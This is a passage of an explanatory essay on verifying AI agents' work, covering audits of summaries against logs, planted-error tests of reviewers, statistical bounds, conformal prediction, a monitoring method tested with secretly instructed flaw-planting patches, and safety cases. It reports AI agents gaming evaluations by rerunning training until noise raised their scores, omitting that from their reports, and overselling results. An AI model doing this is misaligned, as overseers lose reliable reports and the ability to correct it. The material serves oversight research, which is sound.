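An AI model made these judgements, and a second model argued against every verdict of severe overselling. Transluce counted a case as severe only if the session's record alone gave strong evidence that it was. Omissions were harder to detect than false statements because the judging model had to check the whole record to find them. The true rate may therefore be higher than 1.8%, although these sessions may not be typical of coding work.

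Research reports can mislead in the same way. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a new method for training AI models. Neither came close to matching a recent human method. Both repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually make a useless method look better. Their reasoning shows they knew this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both reports described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work those methods were based on. According to Owen and Bye, the reports weren't directly untrue, but researchers had to check every result.

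Reviewers should check a sample of the underlying work instead of relying on the system's summary. They can pick some of the summary's claims at random and look for the command or file that supports each one. The claim that all tests passed, for example, has no support if the log contains no test run.

This doesn't reveal what the report leaves out, so the reviewer should also pick entries from the log and look for them in the report. The hospital's agent reported only one of its forty groupings, so a grouping picked at random from the log would have a 39 in 40 chance of being missing from the report. The log has to come from software that the agent can't edit.

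### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors a reviewer has missed. Researchers test auditors by planting flaws in whole models, and a hospital can test its reviewers by planting errors in reports.

Suppose the hospital takes 20 reports that it has already checked thoroughly and puts one error in each, such as counting some patients twice or leaving out everyone over 80. It mixes them with sound reports in the reviewer's usual work. If the reviewer catches 14 of the 20 errors, the estimated miss rate is 6/20, or 30%.

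Twenty errors is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is wide, from about 12% to 54%. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 12% would miss six or more of the 20 errors only about 2.5% of the time, and a reviewer with a true miss rate of 54% would miss six or fewer equally rarely. With 60 misses out of 200 planted errors, the interval would narrow to between 24% and 37%.

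The hospital can use the miss rate to estimate how many real errors remain. If the reviewer finds seven real errors in a batch of reports and misses 30%, the batch probably contained about ten (7/0.7 = 10), so about three remain. With a miss rate of 12%, about one would remain, and with 54%, about eight. The hospital should also count how many sound reports the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejected every report would catch all 20 planted errors.

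Planted errors probably make reviewers look better than they are, because the errors are ones people have thought of, and a system trained on human approval may make mistakes that are harder to see. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The hospital can reduce this distrust by telling reviewers that some errors are planted and revealing which ones after each round.

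### Making review more reliable

The hospital should limit how much each person reviews. Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from studies of people watching displays, so it may not apply to reading reports. But the hospital can find its own limit by planting errors throughout the day and checking whether the reviewer catches fewer of them later. More checking isn't always better, because in Zhang and colleagues' mathematical model, spreading the same effort over more checks makes each one less reliable. If a reviewer can read ten reports a week properly and the agent produces sixty, the other fifty should count as unreviewed.

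A second reviewer helps most if they see neither the first reviewer's verdict nor the system's answer. If each reviewer misses 30% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, about 15% of errors get past both. The aneurysm experiment suggests that hiding the AI's answer can help inexperienced readers. Where the AI had wrongly flagged an aneurysm, they correctly reported none in 63% of readings when they hadn't seen its answer, compared with 23% when they had.

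The second reviewer should preferably be someone who doesn't normally work with the system. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a simulated AI labelled tissue samples and always got one kind wrong. People who had worked with its advice kept making the same mistake after the advice stopped.

Reviewers also need questions narrow enough to answer. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had to decide whether a whole answer or program was correct. Several easy checks can be safer than one hard one, as with Freivalds' test. Whether an analysis is sound is too broad a question for a hospital manager, but the manager can check in a few minutes whether the log shows how many patients over 80 the agent left out. A statistician still has to decide whether leaving them out made the comparison unfair.

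## How much evidence is enough to accept an output

Once the statistician has answered, the hospital can accept the report, accept it for limited use, send it back for more work, or reject it. The right choice depends on how likely the report is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of cases, and a reviewer tests it on *n* independent random cases. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, a clean record has only a 5% chance of occurring when *np* = 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean trials is therefore about

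*p* = 3/*n*

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, a reviewer can claim that it fails less than 1% of the time, because a system with a higher failure rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. By the same standard, *n* clean trials put an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, so a claim of one failure in a million needs about three million clean trials. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and the reviewer would then need about 470 trials to support "below 1%". Someone who has seen an agent produce 20 good reports can only rule out failure rates above about 14%.

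In 1993, two papers explained what this means for software that must almost never fail. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considers targets as strict as one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that software meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 34 years, but any change to the software would restart the count. Combining several separately written versions doesn't avoid the problem, because showing that they fail independently would take just as much testing.

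Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If the only evidence about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is about 50%. Claiming a much higher chance requires other evidence, such as a proof.

### When the trials don't match the use

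The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are random draws from the cases the system will face in use. People chose what Bun's million assertions test, and many of the assertions exercise the same code, so we can't use the rule to conclude that Bun fails in fewer than three cases in a million.

Choosing the system with the best test record can also make a bad system look good. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If the hospital tries 20 such systems on separate sets of 300 cases, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 63%, so the hospital needs to test the system it picks on 300 new cases.

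Extra trials may not help at all under distribution shift, when real cases differ from the test cases. Suppose every test case concerns a patient under 80, but one real patient in five is 80 or older, and the agent fails on 20% of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 4%, however many younger patients the hospital tests it on. A model that can detect when it is being tested may also behave differently in use, even on the same cases.

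### What an alarm means

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs, of which 50 are bad. A check catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Only 18% of the outputs the check flags are bad, but the check is still useful. About one in 1,950 unflagged outputs is bad, compared with one in 200 of all outputs.

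These results depend on how common bad outputs are. If 2,000 of the 10,000 were bad, the same check would raise 1,800 real alarms and 160 false ones, so 92% of its alarms would be real. But it would miss 200 bad outputs, and an unflagged output would be almost fifty times as likely to be bad as in the earlier example. A vendor who reports only that a check "catches 90%" hasn't given a buyer enough information to work out what share of its alarms are real or how likely an unflagged output is to be bad.

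People then have to investigate the alarms. If each of the 244 costs $50 to investigate, the total is $12,200, or about $270 for each real error flagged. A reviewer who misses 30% of errors would wrongly clear 13 or 14 of the 45, so 18 or 19 bad outputs would get through, including those the automated check missed. Most of these would be the reviewer's misses, so the hospital would gain more by improving the review than by improving the automated check.

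### Adding a second check

A second check might also miss 10% of bad outputs. If its misses are independent of the first check's, only 1% of bad outputs get past both, an average of one bad output in every two batches of this size. But if the two checks' errors are correlated, and the second misses 60% of what the first missed, 6% get past both, or three of the 50 in the batch above.

The second check then catches only two extra errors and could add up to 199 false alarms. At $50 an alarm, the hospital could pay up to about $5,000 for each extra error caught. That would be worth paying to prevent a dangerous prescription, but not to correct a typing mistake.

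The hospital can measure the overlap by planting errors, running the first check, and counting how many of its misses the second check also misses. Because the first check misses only one error in ten, the hospital would need to plant about 200 errors to learn much about the overlap.

### Accepting only the confident answers

Some systems give a confidence level with each answer. A system is *calibrated* if these levels match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To test this, a reviewer groups past answers by confidence level and counts the correct ones in each group. If the hospital's agent labelled 200 discharge notes with 90% confidence and was right on 140 of them, the hospital should treat its "90%" as 70%.

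Calibration alone doesn't make a system's confidence useful. An agent that is correct on 80% of notes and reports 80% confidence for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a doctor choose which notes to read. If its confidence tends to be higher when it is correct, the hospital can use *selective acceptance*, which means accepting the confident answers and sending the rest to a person.

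*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, provides a guarantee even if the system is badly calibrated. For the discharge notes, it could work like this:

1. A doctor labels 99 random notes as planned or unplanned readmissions.
2. For each note, the hospital calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the doctor's label.
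3. The hospital sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as its cutoff. Suppose this is 0.6.
4. For each new note, it keeps every label with a score of 0.6 or less, which means every label the agent considers at least 40% likely.

If the agent gives "planned" a probability of 95%, only that label remains, and the hospital accepts it. If the agent gives the two labels probabilities of 55% and 45%, both remain, and a doctor reads the note.

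The labels that remain will include the right one at least 90% of the time. If the new note comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and 90 of those places are at or below the cutoff. This assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the 100 notes is equally likely. Notes from a new hospital or a change in how doctors write notes would break this assumption.

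The 90% is an average over all notes, including those that keep both labels. If 40% of notes keep both labels, those notes can't count as errors, so all the errors fall among the other 60%, and up to one in six of the labels that the hospital accepts automatically could be wrong. The error rate could also be much higher for some patients than for others. If the hospital cares mainly about the labels it accepts, it can fix a confidence cutoff in advance and have a doctor read 300 randomly chosen notes above it. If the doctor finds no mistakes, the error rate among similar notes is probably below 1%.

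### Adjusting caution during use

In May 2026, Overman and Bayati, in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, described a related method that doesn't need future cases to resemble past ones. An agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score, *U*. One of the options must be a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. A group of overseers, which can be weaker models, also score every option. The penalty Δ for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and their scores for the fallback. The method picks the action with the highest value of

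*U* − λΔ

The number λ controls how cautious the method is. After each action, someone finds out whether it did harm, and the method updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the target rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.3 and a target of 5%, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful one. If more than 5% of actions do harm, λ rises until the method always chooses the fallback, which stops the harm.

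Overman and Bayati prove that after *T* actions the rate of harm is at most α + (*L*/η + 1)/*T*, where *L* is how far λ must rise from its starting value to force the fallback every time. If *L* is 3, the rate could exceed the target by up to 11 percentage points after 100 actions and up to 1.1 points after 1,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the cases, but it requires the overseers' scores for the fallback to differ at least slightly from their scores for any other action.

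The researchers tested the method on 300 real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each bug: a quick one that served as the fallback, a more careful one and a thorough one. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch alongside a few random files from the project.

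| Method | Flawed patches accepted | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quick patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but the benefit was small. With a target of 5%, it fixed about seven more bugs than the quick patches and accepted 15 patches with planted flaws. Picking the thorough patch at random 9% of the time, and the quick one otherwise, would also have let through about 5% flawed patches and fixed about 13.5% of the bugs. The ten overseers therefore raised the share of bugs fixed by less than one percentage point over random picking.

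Random picking would hit the target only if someone knew in advance how often the agent planted flaws. In another test, the researchers raised the chance of a sabotage instruction from 20% to 80% partway through, and their method stayed within about two points of its target. In a text-based game with ethical choices and a target of 15%, the method cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent scored about as well as it did without oversight.

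This approach suits small, frequent errors that somebody will discover. The hospital could use it for discharge notes, with a doctor's reading as the fallback, as long as the doctor also checked enough of the agent's labels to find its mistakes. The hospital couldn't use it for the claim that the drug works, because it might never find out that it had accepted a false claim. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the approach is also poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, since it learns only from harm that has already happened.

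### The cost of being wrong

Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *L* the cost of accepting a wrong one, and *G* the cost of rejecting a right one. Accepting loses *pL* on average, and rejecting loses (1 − *p*)*G*, so accepting is better when

*p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*)

Suppose switching every patient to a useless drug would cost the hospital $2 million, and rejecting a useful drug would cost $500,000. The hospital should then accept the drug only if the chance that it is useless is below 20%. If accepting a useless drug would cost 99 times as much as rejecting a useful one, the threshold falls to 1%.

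These numbers change if the decision can be reversed. If the hospital tries the drug on one ward first, a mistake does much less harm, and the trial also produces new evidence. But a decision is only reversible if someone notices the problem in time. Knight Capital could have turned its trading system off at any moment, and it still lost over $460 million in 45 minutes.

| Decision | When it makes sense |
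|---|---|
| Accept | The checks cover the whole claim, and the remaining chance of error is below the threshold |
| Restrict | The evidence covers only some uses, or a limited trial would keep mistakes small and reversible |
| Send back | A specific missing check could change the decision |
| Reject | A check has shown that the claim is false, or no affordable check could bring the risk below the threshold |

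The hospital should send the report back if the agent hasn't disclosed its forty groupings. If the reduction then appears again in records the agent never saw, and a statistician finds the patients comparable, a trial on one ward would be reasonable.

### Safety cases

The hospital now has a doctor's sample, a statistician's opinion and several automated checks, and someone has to explain what they show together. Engineers in dangerous industries do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

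A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. A good case also lists its *defeaters*, the facts that would make the argument fail. For the hospital, the main claim could be that trying the drug on one ward is safe and worthwhile.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent counted readmissions correctly | A doctor found no mistakes in 300 random notes | All the notes came from one hospital |
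| The reduction isn't a lucky grouping | It appeared again in a year of records held back from the agent | The agent had access to that year |
| The patients were comparable | A statistician adjusted for age and illness | Doctors gave the drug to patients with more help at home |
| The ward would notice a mistake | Staff compare readmissions every month | The ward has too few patients to show a difference |

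The argument explains why this evidence supports the main claim. If the count is right, the result isn't luck, and the patients were comparable, then the drug is the most likely explanation left. Writers sometimes leave out this argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that uses test results to support the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the two.

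Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, applied the idea to advanced AI and sorted the arguments into four kinds. A developer could argue that a system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent it from doing so, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to judge whether companies comply with future rules.

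### How OpenAI uses them

OpenAI published its guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026, while it had paused training of its most capable models. The company proposes that developers be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on frontier models. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star". It doubts that AI can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

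According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation has to cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors it. A colleague then looks for weaknesses in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to reply. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. If someone discovers a fact that could undermine the case, such as a new security hole, the company has to start a plan to pause all the affected training. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the approach beyond training, adding one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another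 before public release.

The dissent report and the pause plan are the most valuable parts because they make someone look for defeaters and decide in advance what to do if they find one. A hospital could copy both at little cost.

### Objections to safety cases

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think AI developers have often misunderstood them. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until the system retires. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. AI developers have mostly used safety cases to argue that a finished model is safe to release because nobody found anything wrong with it. That can become "paper safety", in which the safety case only serves to approve a decision the company has already made. OpenAI's September guidelines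 address part of this criticism because they apply during training.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a more basic worry, that writing a case for safety would distort researchers' judgement. He would prefer that they concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. A well-run safety case does this, but a team that wants to continue its training run still has a strong reason to find its own argument convincing, and a dissent report helps only if its author can write freely.

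Recent events at OpenAI give reason to doubt that its staff can. In October the company fired three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme, for allegedly breaking rules on sensitive information, which the researchers dispute. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They ask OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors in the company, though they don't object to safety cases. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports a similar complaint from David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for the 12 launches. He blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and wants AI companies to have redundant protections like those of nuclear plants, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

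Safety cases also leave open how much risk is acceptable and who decides. Safety engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. As Feakins and colleagues point out, if a model has any chance of causing human extinction, the severity seems infinite and the calculation gives no usable answer. They suggest the British principle of making a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. This works well for a chemical plant, but it doesn't resolve the problem for extinction, because no cost is out of proportion to an infinite harm.

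### Whether to install the new Bun

For example, a company might run its online shop on the old version of Bun and have to decide whether to install the rewritten one. It should claim only that the shop will work at least as well as before. Full compatibility with Node.js doesn't matter to a shop that already runs on Bun.

The company picks 30,000 requests at random from last month's records and runs each one on two copies of the shop, one with the old Bun and one with the new. If every reply matches, probably fewer than one request in 10,000 behaves differently. A shop that gets a million requests a day could still send up to 100 altered replies in that time. That is tolerable for product pages, since a customer can reload them, but probably not for payments.

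Three reasons for doubt remain. Last month's requests may not resemble those made during a holiday sale. A slow memory leak wouldn't show up in a short test. Attackers choose their requests deliberately, so a random sample gives little evidence about security. Copies of Claude have already reviewed the new code, so the company would do better to use a different kind of check, such as a tool that sends Bun large amounts of malformed input.

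The company should restrict the new version at first. For two weeks, it could run the new version on one server in twenty, for product pages only, with software that switches traffic back to the old version if errors or memory use exceed a preset limit. If the new version replies differently to a request than the old one does, the company can send that request to Bun's developers as a test case they can run. Payments can stay on the old version until the company has replayed several hundred thousand past payments, including some from the last holiday sale, in a test system that doesn't charge anyone.
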